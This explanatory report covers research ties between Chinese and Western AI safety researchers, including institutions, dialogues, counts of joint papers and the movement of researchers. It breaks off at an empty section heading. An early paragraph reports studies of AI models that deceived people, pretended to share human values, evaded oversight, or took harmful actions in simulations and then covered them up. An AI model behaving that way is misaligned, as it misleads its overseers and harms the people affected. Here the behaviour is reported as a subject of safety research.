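# Research ties between Chinese and Western AI safety researchers

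## Who the researchers are and what ties connect them

Since the late 2010s, Chinese and Western AI safety researchers have written papers together, worked at each other's institutions, met at conferences and held private scientific dialogues. The group is small enough that the same people appear as co-authors, conference speakers and signatories of joint warnings. Governments have made contact harder. The United States screens foreign students and visitors, and has put Chinese AI companies and universities on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. China requires some of its scientists to get approval before travelling abroad. No single record shows how much collaboration remains or what limits it.

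### What AI safety research is

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The harm may come from misuse (someone gets a chatbot to help with a chemical weapon), from behaviour that the developers did not intend, or from a system that people can no longer control. Alignment is the part of the field that tries to make a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

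The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which causes some confusion. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) point out in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that these evaluations mainly aim to keep out politically sensitive content. A Chinese document may also use *anquan* for keeping a chatbot under human control, which is a different task.

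Chinese and Western researchers both study deception by AI models, a problem that matters to developers in China and the West alike. Developers check a model before release largely by watching what it does, so a test is of little use if the model behaves well only while being tested. Singer and colleagues cite reports from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic of systems that deceived people to reach a goal, pretended to share human values or evaded oversight. In China, a team that included Xu Wei of Tsinghua University ran 14,400 trials in which 12 leading language models made high-stakes decisions in simulated settings such as a war or a pandemic. Many of the models chose harmful actions without any malicious instruction and then tried to cover them up, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from Beijing. Models with stronger reasoning often did worse.

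### The main groups

Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter, has tracked Chinese AI safety research for several years. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month over the preceding six months and named 11 key research groups. By April 2026 there were 57 papers a month and 28 key groups, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), which cites Concordia's latest edition. A single month is not strictly comparable with a six-month average, and Concordia decides which papers qualify, but a count of about 36 for June 2025 suggests steady growth.

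Universities house 20 of the 28 groups. The names that matter most on the Chinese side are these:

- Tsinghua University in Beijing is the hub. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), leads an institute there, as do Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.
- Peking University, also in Beijing, has a research group that works on alignment.
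- Fudan University in Shanghai has safety researchers and a centre for AI governance.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers in Concordia's 2026 count.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), another state-backed laboratory, hosts a conference that has put Chinese and Western safety researchers on the same panel.
- Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing that tests models, reports on Chinese safety work in English and brings Chinese and foreign experts together.
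- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a coalition of eight institutions, among them Tsinghua, Peking University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI.

CnAISDA presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in 2023. Singer and colleagues found that its main function was to represent China in international discussions and that, unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test advanced models itself, although several of its members run their own tests. Its leaders say the Chinese government supports it, but the exact relationship is unclear.

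Safety research has a larger non-profit sector in the West than in China. In an essay summarised by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and argued that the country's rules on charities and foreign non-profits push the work into established institutions. Western researchers include university groups at Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford, the Mila institute in Montreal, and the safety teams of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative studies how governments and companies could manage AI risks, including across borders.

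Researchers from these last two organisations led *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Although the paper studies cooperation with China, none of its 22 authors lists an institution there.

### The kinds of tie

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination from collaboration, which helps in sorting the contacts between Chinese and Western researchers. Coordination means that parties acknowledge a shared view or agree to pursue a common goal, then work separately, as when scientists sign the same warning. Collaboration means that they do the work together, such as designing an experiment.

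A joint paper is the most visible form of collaboration. The term covers any paper whose authors list at least one institution in China and one in a Western country, whatever the authors' nationality. "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress", a 2024 article in the journal *Science*, has the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as first author and Yao and Xue among his co-authors. It counts as a joint paper, though it is a policy argument and not a report of an experiment. A company's name doesn't always show which country its researchers work in. A 2025 technical paper on how language models refuse harmful requests came from City University of Hong Kong, Harbin Institute of Technology and Microsoft. Microsoft has run a research institute in China since 1998, so whether the paper links China with the West depends on where its Microsoft authors work.

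Some people have career ties to both communities. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI formerly worked at a Peking University institute and is now also a research affiliate at Oxford, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Kwan Yee Ng*. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, studied at Harvard, Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong, wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter and presented research at DeepMind, according to the profile *Brian Tse* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which lists Tse as an affiliate. Such people can explain each side to the other, though an affiliation may involve weekly work or only a listing on a website.

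Conferences bring together researchers who might otherwise never meet. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI safety campaigner based in the United States, raised the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute, and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. CnAISDA followed eight months later. Singer and colleagues treat the panel as the first public sign that such a body might appear. However, the British and American institutes had already provided a model, so the panel may have mostly revealed an existing plan.

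Joint reports and research agendas require less of their contributors than a shared experiment does, and they bring together a wider range of people. Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose writers include Ng and people from Oxford, Berkeley and the Alan Turing Institute in London. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations contributed, according to *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), a summary from Fudan's governance centre. An agenda, such as the Singapore Consensus of 2025, also lists the problems that its contributors think researchers should work on next, but it does not commit anyone to working on them together.

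*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines Track II dialogue as unofficial dialogue between non-state actors from different countries, meant to build relationships and solve problems. Examples include IDAIS and the long-running exchange on AI and national security between Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua and American think tanks. Participants in these unofficial meetings can still have ties to government, and a former vice minister, for instance, can relay messages to officials at home.

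The last tie is that researchers read and reuse each other's published work, which requires no contact. In January 2025, a team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, showed that a debate between two strong models can help a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The team combined two ideas that OpenAI researchers had published, debate in 2018 and "weak-to-strong generalization" in 2023. The paper had no OpenAI authors. Company policies also spread through publication. Concordia AI reported that when a Chinese government think tank followed up on safety commitments that 17 Chinese firms had made in December 2024, it pointed the firms to OpenAI's and Anthropic's published risk frameworks.

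AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), by a fellow at GovAI, examines how far the wider Chinese public reads Western safety writing. It draws on 61 mainland Chinese sources about four Western essays on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Of these sources, 85% described the essays neutrally, and two of the essays probably reached more than a million readers each. But only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. One financial outlet translated nearly all of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Overall, the sources conveyed the essays' technical warnings better than their politics. The evidence covers media audiences, and the article extends its findings to laboratories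 and ministries by inference.

Western researchers depend on a few translators to read Chinese work. Jeffrey Ding, an American academic, publishes Chinese documents in English in the ChinAI newsletter. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, for example, includes a translated safety report from a Chinese government think tank. The China AI Bulletin, a newer newsletter, says it exists because people discussing international coordination often have an "incomplete or outdated picture" of Chinese work.

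### A short chronology

- Late 2010s: a small group of Chinese scientists began to voice concern about catastrophic risks from AI. In 2018 the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published a guide to coordination between China and the West on such risks, as it recalls in 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*.
- 2021: China's science ministry published ethical norms under which AI must always remain under human control.
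- May 2023: Chinese and Western scientists signed a one-sentence statement that AI could pose a risk of human extinction.
- October 2023: the first IDAIS meeting produced a joint statement.
- November 2023: China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva.
- November 2024: the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
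- February 2025: CnAISDA launched in Paris.
- July 2025: CnAISDA hosted the first plenary on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event noted.
- February 2026: the second International AI Safety Report appeared.
- March 2026: a dispute broke out over Chinese participation in NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
- May 2026: at a summit in Beijing the two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.
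- July 2026: President Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference for the first time, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Bengio and Xue both spoke at Concordia's forum there.
- September 2026: the governments proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, as Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported. Days later a summit in Washington set up a standing dialogue, with its next meeting due by November, according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*.
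- October 2026: a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI in San Francisco.
- November 2026: the United States and nine allies signed a declaration on securing the AI supply chain against China, as noted by Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*.

### Reading the evidence together

The visit to OpenAI shows what news reports and databases of papers each leave out. Maxwell, relaying a Politico report, describes a briefing for technical staff on China's approach to AI safety, further meetings in New York and Washington, and earlier discussions hosted by Concordia that included Google DeepMind. Ng said the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing the development of advanced AI if the United States did the same. Such a conversation could matter more than a dozen papers, but it would not appear in a database of papers. The news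 report, however, cannot show whether anyone at OpenAI later changed an experiment or wrote to a colleague in Beijing.

Concordia counts the Chinese papers, reports on the conferences, hosts some of the meetings and sends the delegations. Its figures are often the only ones available, but its purpose is to promote contact between Chinese and Western researchers, which is a reason to compare its figures with records that others have compiled.

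A drop in the number of joint Chinese-Western papers may mean that researchers have stopped working together or that they now work in the same place, and their career histories can show which. Suppose that a doctoral student leaves Tsinghua for Berkeley and keeps writing with a former supervisor in Beijing. Each new paper counts as joint. If the supervisor then moves to Berkeley too, their new papers no longer count as joint, even if they write as many as before.

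## What counts of joint papers show

Researchers in China and the United States write more AI papers together than researchers in any other two countries. Several studies put the peak of this work in 2019, though their results for later years differ. There is much less evidence on joint AI safety papers. China became the most frequent foreign partner of American safety researchers in 2017, but most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

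### How researchers count joint papers

To count joint papers, a researcher picks a database, decides which of its papers are about AI or AI safety, works out which countries the authors' institutions are in, and chooses how much credit each country gets. Any of these choices can change the result by more than the trend under study.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, runs a public dashboard of national AI research. According to its documentation, ETO's *Country Activity Tracker*, the dashboard's mostly English-language sources miss many Chinese-language papers. Papers with an American co-author are more likely to be in English, so the dashboard probably misses a larger share of China's total output than of its joint papers. If so, joint papers make up a smaller share of Chinese research than the dashboard shows.

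Definitions of AI differ too. *Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration*, by the US government's science statistics agency, NCSES, counts 13,631 articles with authors in both countries from 2003 to 2022. The South China Morning Post's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* cites a Stanford report that found about 9,660 for 2021 alone. Stanford's count for one year is about 70% of the NCSES count for two decades. Politics can't explain a gap this large, so the two teams must have used different sets of papers. Totals from different studies therefore can't be compared, and a trend is only meaningful within one study.

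ETO assigns countries with software that reads the institutions listed under the authors' names, and some papers end up with the wrong country or none. ETO's *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics* describes whole counting, in which a paper counts once for every pair of countries among its authors' institutions. A paper from New York University, Oxford and Peking University adds one each to the US–UK, US–China and China–UK counts, and adding a Harvard author would not change that.

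The alternative is fractional counting, which gives a pair of countries less credit when authors from other countries are also involved. A paper by one American and one Australian gives that pair more credit than a paper that also has three German authors. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, uses this method. Fractional counting suits a study of close working relationships, because a survey paper with 40 authors in ten countries is weak evidence that any two of them work closely together.

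### AI research as a whole

One recent study, from the University of Technology Sydney, runs up to 2025. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million publications in Web of Science, a commercial index of research papers, and divided the years since 2000 into four phases:

- 2000–2009: Western countries led a network with a single centre.
- 2010–2016: China rose and became a second centre.
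- 2017–2021: collaboration reached its peak while political relations worsened.
- 2022–2025: the network began to split into two, one cluster around China and the other around the United States.

The Wire China reported in *The AI Science Separation* (2026) that AI partnership between the two countries peaked in 2019. It interviewed Marina Zhang, the first author of a study that is itself a joint paper, since Zhang works in Sydney and the other three authors work at institutions in China.

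ASPI also found a peak in 2019, in a wider set of more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies, including AI. Nearly half of China's international collaborations involved American scientists in 2016. The figure is now slightly more than one in four, although the United States is still China's largest partner. Both studies draw on Web of Science and would share any flaw in it, so their agreement on 2019 is weaker evidence than it looks.

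ASPI also calculates what it calls collaboration intensity:

I(A,B) = C(A,B) / √(R_A × R_B)

Here C(A,B) is the weighted amount of joint work between countries A and B in a year, and R_A and R_B are their total research outputs. On this measure, US–China collaboration is drifting back to its 2005 level. There could still be far more joint research than in 2005, because the measure is relative to total output. ASPI's data contain five times as many papers for 2024 as for 2005, and China's share of world output rose from 13% to nearly 40%, so Chinese output grew about fifteenfold. Even if American output had not grown, joint work would have had to almost quadruple to keep the intensity constant.

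Papers at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, give a simpler example of a number that rises while a share falls. The magazine WIRED counted papers there with authors in both the United States and China. It found 134 among 4,497 papers in 2024 and 141 among 5,290 in 2025. Division gives the shares:

- 2024: 134 / 4,497 = 2.98%
- 2025: 141 / 5,290 = 2.67%

The number of joint papers rose by 5%, but their share of the conference's papers fell because the conference grew by 18%. To keep their share, joint papers would have had to number about 158. The fall may be due to chance rather than a real change. If each year's papers were a random draw, a difference in shares at least this large would occur about one time in three.

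The count is a useful check on personal impressions. Ren Mengye of New York University, the conference's communications chair in 2025, told The Wire China that he had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. That conference alone had 141 US–China papers, but they made up only about 3% of the total, so someone could easily get that impression.

Sources also disagree about whether the number of joint AI papers rose or fell from 2020 to 2021. The Stanford report, which Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022) describes, showed a fall from above 10,000 to about 9,660. ETO's tracker showed a rise of about 3%, although ETO noted that a Japanese government analysis found a 5% fall in joint US–China papers across all fields. Timing may explain some of the disagreement, because Stanford published its figures in March 2022, when databases were probably still adding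 papers from 2021.

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, asked whether two countries write more or fewer papers together than their size would predict. They used nearly 2 million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 from OpenAlex, an open database. Raw counts can mislead. In one of their examples, French researchers wrote 198 papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians in 2021, but the tie mattered more to Tunisia because France accounted for almost 15% of its joint papers, compared with about 5% of Italy's.

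To adjust for this, the team built random versions of the world's collaboration network for each year. Each country kept, on average, its real number of partner countries and joint papers, but its partners were chosen at random. These networks give an expected number of joint papers for each pair of countries. The z-score is the gap between the real and expected numbers, measured in standard deviations. For example, if the random networks average 1,000 papers for a pair, with a standard deviation of 50, and the real number is 800, the z-score is (800 − 1,000) / 50 = −4, a shortfall far too large to be chance.

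By this measure, China and the United States have moved apart since the early 2000s. They published more joint papers, but the number fell further below what the random networks predicted. A z-score can grow simply because there are more papers, but when the team corrected for this, the divergence became stronger. From 2017 to 2021, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with only 17, mostly neighbours and countries with historical links to it, such as Pakistan and Vietnam.

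Chinese researchers finding more partners at home as China's universities grew does not explain the shortfall. That would lower the share of Chinese papers with American authors even if relations were perfect, but the random networks contain only international papers, so the shortfall is relative to the partners each country found elsewhere abroad. The timing counts against a purely political explanation, because the divergence began more than a decade before the US restrictions of the late 2010s. The study covers papers only up to 2021.

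China and the United States can therefore be each other's largest partners and still work together less than their size would suggest. Digital Science, a research technology company, found in its own database that China was the top AI research partner of the United States, Britain and the European Union (Ellis, 2025, *New report shows China dominates in AI research*). China relied less on each of them than each relied on China.

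### AI safety papers

The most direct evidence on safety is a chart by Bucknall and colleagues, who used ETO's tracker to find how often American safety researchers co-wrote papers with researchers in each foreign country. China overtook Britain as the leading partner in 2017 and kept the lead through 2022. The team left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. A paper with American, Chinese and British authors counts towards both China and Britain, so the countries' percentages can't be added up to give the share of American safety papers with any foreign author.

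"AI safety" in this chart is a broad category. ETO trained a machine learning model to pick out papers on safety, security and related concerns, and in ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* it says that the model sometimes selects papers that don't belong. By this definition, safety made up only about 2% of AI research between 2018 and 2023. A newer page, ETO's *AI safety*, gives each country's output of English-language safety papers up to 2024:

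| Country | Papers, 2019–2024 | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 39.8 |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 32.0 |

The Chinese total works out at 94 papers a month, about six times the rate that Concordia AI reported in 2024. Concordia looks for research on the most advanced systems, whereas ETO counts a much wider range of work. Tsinghua University produced 588 of the papers in ETO's count, second only to Carnegie Mellon University with 646.

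These figures are rough. In ETO's earlier edition, American authors contributed to 30% of safety papers for 2018–2023, compared with 21% for 2019–2024 in the newer one. China's share was 12% in both. The two periods share five of their six years, so real events are very unlikely to have caused the nine-point drop in the American share. The more likely cause is ETO's overhaul of the underlying database in October 2025. A similar revision could change the share of joint safety papers by a few points.

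China is the leading foreign partner of the United States in both AI safety research and AI research as a whole, but it contributes a smaller share of the safety work. Digital Science found that in 2024 China published as many AI papers as the United States, Britain and the European Union combined, while in ETO's safety data it has little more than half the American total. Because Chinese researchers make up a smaller share of the safety field, Americans have fewer possible partners in China.

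The chart also cannot show whether joint safety papers declined as a share of the field after 2019, as joint AI papers did, because a country can remain the largest partner while the partnership shrinks. ETO's dataset does list joint safety papers by year for each pair of countries and mark incomplete years, so the series can be extended as those years are completed.

A more recent study, *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), covers the neighbouring field of research on bias in AI systems, meaning errors that harm particular groups of people. It collected 692 papers by searching several databases, following citations and checking each paper's relevance by hand. Only 13 of the papers joined American and Chinese institutions. Americans wrote more often with colleagues in Britain (29 papers), Canada (17) and Germany (14). The 13 joint papers made up about one in five of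 the 60 papers with a Chinese institution, but only about one in thirty of the 389 with an American one.

Bias research may be a special case. China's share of authors was 1.5% in general work on fairness, the largest part of the field, compared with about 19% in work on language models and on recommender systems. Much of the fairness work concerns American institutions such as criminal courts, which may give Chinese researchers less reason to take part. Thirteen papers over about a decade are also too few to show a trend. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that China is the main foreign partner of American researchers in every part of the wider safety field.

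### Britain, Europe and Canada

Britain is China's largest European partner in AI research. It ranks second overall and Australia third, both far behind the United States, according to ETO data reported in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). The data include more than 46,000 joint US–China papers over a decade.

Europe, counted as one partner, has passed the United States in joint AI papers with China, according to Science|Business' *Europe overtakes US as biggest artificial intelligence research partner with China*. The article reports findings from the EU-funded project Reconnect China, which also found that joint AI papers between China and Europe grew more than tenfold from 2011 to 2022. The project included Britain, Switzerland and Norway in Europe. About 44% of the papers involved Britain, and nine of the ten European universities with the most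 joint papers were British. *AI entanglements*, from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, found nearly 37,000 joint English-language papers between Europe and China from 2017 to 2022.

China accounts for a quarter of Britain's AI research collaborations, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of UK’s AI research collaborations done with China*. But ASPI found that British collaboration with China levelled off from 2021 after adjusting for growth in research, and Gallo and colleagues found that Britain and Germany had been moving towards the United States and away from China since 2000. Like the United States, Britain seems to have many joint papers with China but fewer than its size would predict.

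Gallo and colleagues placed Canada, by contrast, in a group with France, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan and Israel that drew closer to both China and the United States. They suggest that such countries could act as bridges. This is plausible for safety research, because Canada has a strong group in Montreal around Yoshua Bengio, who wrote the 2024 *Science* article with Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. But it is hard to test with ETO's data, which leave out any pair of countries with fewer than 25 joint safety papers in a year.

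### Influence without co-authorship

Gallo and colleagues also compared citations, which can be a sign of influence between researchers who never write together. Citations between China and the United States rose over time but, like joint papers, fell increasingly short of the expected number. So reading each other's work did not simply replace co-authorship. Because the measure adds citations in both directions, it cannot show whether American researchers ignore Chinese work more than Chinese researchers ignore American work.

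Reusing models is a more practical form of influence. WIRED also looked for NeurIPS papers from one country that used AI models from the other. A researcher in Beijing who downloads an American model and tests its safety training depends heavily on American work, yet the resulting paper may list only Chinese institutions. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that Western researchers invented the basic design of today's models, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models have since changed how the industry works. Safety researchers particularly benefit from this exchange because they can examine a model's internal workings only if they can obtain the model.

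Safety ideas also travel through the press. The AI Frontiers study looked at how Chinese media received four Western essays on superintelligence. It found the best coverage on two WeChat accounts devoted to AI, each with millions of followers. State-affiliated bodies took little part, though one state media outlet covered two of the essays and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. Some Chinese articles left out criticism of the Communist Party. The author thought this was probably the editors' own choice, because the original essays were freely available in China.

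Page views are a weak measure of influence on research. Discussions of one essay on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew nearly 280,000 views, but the figure doesn't show whether a viewer was an engineer at an AI company or a curious student. A citation at least shows that a researcher thought the earlier work worth mentioning.

### Limits of the measure

A count of joint papers leaves out projects that never began, including those that researchers turned down. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that he was very careful about dealing with colleagues in China because he feared unwanted scrutiny, even though all his research was public.

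A count also gives every paper the same weight. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024) drew on 5 million AI papers and found that joint work had more impact. If so, losing a joint paper would mean losing more impact than losing an average one. However, leading researchers are more likely to have partners abroad, so some of the extra impact may come from the researchers themselves rather than the collaboration.

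Papers appear long after the work behind them. NeurIPS set its 2026 submission deadline for May and its conference for December, so at least seven months separate a finished paper from its presentation, and the research usually takes months before that. The first NeurIPS papers submitted after the dispute of March 2026 are not due to be presented until December 2026. Journals are often slower, and their papers take more time to appear in databases. Counts for 2024 or 2025 partly reflect decisions researchers made a year or more earlier.

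Some apparent collaborations involve only one person. A professor in California who also holds an honorary or part-time post in Shanghai may list both institutions, and under whole counting even a paper written alone could then link the two countries. Across all fields, the number of researchers who listed both American and Chinese affiliations fell by more than 20% between 2019 and 2021, according to an analysis for *Nature* cited by *Scientific American*. Some may have given up a second job, and others may have only stopped listing a title that had become risky. Dropping the title from papers would lower the count of joint papers even if everyone kept working with the same people.

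Gallo et al. and Shrestha et al. both treat Hong Kong as separate from China, so neither study counts a paper by researchers in Hong Kong and Berkeley as a US–China paper. A database that includes Hong Kong in China would give a higher number for the same research.

Because affiliation says nothing about nationality, the counts also leave out papers that Chinese-born researchers at American universities write with their colleagues there.

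## Where Chinese-born AI researchers train and work

Most of the leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 are still there. Newer researchers more often stay in China from the start, and a growing share of those who train abroad return to China. These findings cover all AI researchers. Nobody appears to have counted safety researchers separately, so the evidence about them comes from individual careers.

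Most of the studies count researchers as Chinese if their bachelor's degree is from a Chinese university, so someone who left Beijing at 17 to study in Toronto doesn't count. This is a rough proxy for where a person grew up, but researchers usually list their degrees on their web pages and rarely list their nationality.

### The researchers who were in the United States in 2019

The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, once traced the careers of 675 authors of papers at NeurIPS 2019. Exactly 100 of them had a Chinese first degree and were at a US institution. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, looked up where those 100 people were six years later:

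- 87 were still at US institutions. Of these, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.
- Ten had left for Chinese companies or universities.
- Three were at institutions in other countries.

Thirteen departures in six years is a little over 2% a year. With only 100 people in the sample, sampling error alone means the true share who stayed could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%.

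Leading Chinese AI researchers stayed in the United States at about the usual rate for Chinese scientists there, despite visa delays, the pandemic and several years of public suspicion. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, cites American government data on everyone from China who earned a US doctorate in science or engineering. From the early 2000s to the late 2010s, 85–95% stayed for at least five years, and 83% of the 2017–19 graduates were still there in 2023.

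The ten who went to China had disproportionate influence. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

### The authors of 2025

A follow-up of people who had already moved can't show how many others never came, so researchers take a new sample of conference authors every few years. The latest sample is in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They used AI tools to trace 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. The exact sample size comes from 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news summary of an article by Ma.

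This table combines their figures for 2022 and 2025 with those of Sheehan and Zhuang for 2019:

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

Small differences between years may come from definitions. For example, Sheehan and Zhuang put the American share of authors in 2022 at 42%, not 46%.

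Chinese-trained researchers working outside China have kept a steady share of the conference's authors. In 2019, 29% of all authors were Chinese-trained and 63% of those worked outside China, which comes to 18% of the total. The same calculation gives 20% for 2022 and 18% for 2025. Their number has grown, because the conference accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. The percentages in the last row of the table fell because the group working in China grew faster, from 11% of all authors to 39%.

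Among NeurIPS authors who work in the United States, the share with a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025, even though Chinese graduates have become less likely to work there. The share rose because the number of Chinese graduates grew fast enough to outweigh that decline.

The Economist separately analysed a random sample of 600 NeurIPS 2025 papers by almost 4,000 researchers. It found that 68% of authors with Chinese first degrees worked in China, close to Carnegie's 69%. It estimated that 51% of all authors began their careers in China, six percentage points below Carnegie's figure, so the direction of change in this share is more certain than its exact level.

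Both analyses rely on the same conference, so they would share its biases. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers work at companies that publish little. The figures therefore probably understate how many top researchers work in the United States. This matters particularly for safety research, because Anthropic and OpenAI publish much of theirs on their own websites.

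### What "30 to 1" means

In October 2026 The New York Times reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States, only one person in China had made the opposite journey. The Straits Times carried the article as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). A summary by the Indian news agency IANS, *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), presents the figure as one researcher moving from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers in America, though some readers took it to be about Chinese researchers going home.

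The figure from the Carnegie study compares people with Chinese first degrees who work in the United States with people with American first degrees who work in China. Returnees, such as a Tsinghua graduate who earns a doctorate at Berkeley and then takes a job in Beijing, are in neither group. The study's tables of origin and workplace do not distinguish them from classmates who never left China.

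The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022, so the imbalance seems to have shrunk, but the number of Americans involved is very small. About 3,500 people in the 2025 sample, or 34%, worked in the United States. If 35% of them had a Chinese first degree, as The Economist found in its own sample, that is about 1,200 people, and a ratio of 30 to 1 implies about 40 Americans in China. Ten more would have lowered the ratio to about 24 to 1. The 2022 sample was much smaller, so its ratio may depend on a handful of people.

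Carnegie's "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 is also easy to misread. It closely matches the number of authors working in the United States minus the number who took a first degree there (34% − 13% = 21% of 10,280, or about 2,160), so it probably reflects decades of migration rather than arrivals in 2025.

### Why returns can grow while most people stay

Most of the researchers in the 2019 sample had chosen an American university years earlier, when China offered few chances to do leading work in the field. By 2025, 81 of the 87 who remained were professors or company employees. People finishing a doctorate now have different options. Sheehan told KrASIA, in *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, that in 2025 there were "lots of opportunities" for leading AI work in China. ByteDance, Ant Group and Kuaishou were among the Chinese companies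 recruiting at that year's NeurIPS. A doctoral student at the University of Texas guessed that about 30% of the AI researchers around them returned to China.

That guess is close to The Economist's estimate. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from abroad, 12% were working in China in 2019 and 28% in 2025. The 2025 figure is compatible with the ten returnees among Sheehan and Zhuang's 100, because newer researchers could be returning at a higher rate. For example, if 10% of 1,000 older researchers with foreign degrees and 46% of 1,000 newer ones had gone home, the combined share would be 28%. The Economist's group also includes people who went home straight after graduating and people who studied in countries other than the United States.

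Evidence from other sciences suggests the same, though it is easy to read too much into it. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists left American posts for China in the first eight months of 2026. Its main figures come from a study summarised in *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China’s Economy and Institutions. The number of scientists moving to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and more than half of all returnees came from the United States.

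The Stanford study covers elite journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences, but not AI conferences. It infers ethnicity from names, so an American-born scientist called Chen who moves to Shanghai counts as a returnee. The number of returnees rose 45-fold, but the chance of returning rose less, because far more Chinese scientists were working abroad in 2022 than in 2004. The American doctorate data are a better guide to that chance. In those data, the share who stay fell from about 90% to 83%, so the share who leave rose from about 10% to 17%.

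Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a policy institute, told Times Higher Education that some researchers lose their international collaborators when they return to China. In the Stanford data, scientists in China who began working with a returnee saw a citation-based measure of their quality rise by about 8% in the first year and 15% after three years, even though they already had co-authors abroad. Access to international networks may be one of several reasons, according to the study.

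None of these studies can yet show the effect of the latest American restrictions, because a fifth-year doctoral student who presented at NeurIPS in December 2025 had applied to graduate school around the end of 2020. Enrolment figures show changes sooner. Simon reports that the number of Chinese students in the United States, at all levels and in all subjects, peaked at 372,000 in 2019. The breakdown by subject in the same brief implies a total of about 266,000 for 2024–25, more than a quarter lower.

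### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

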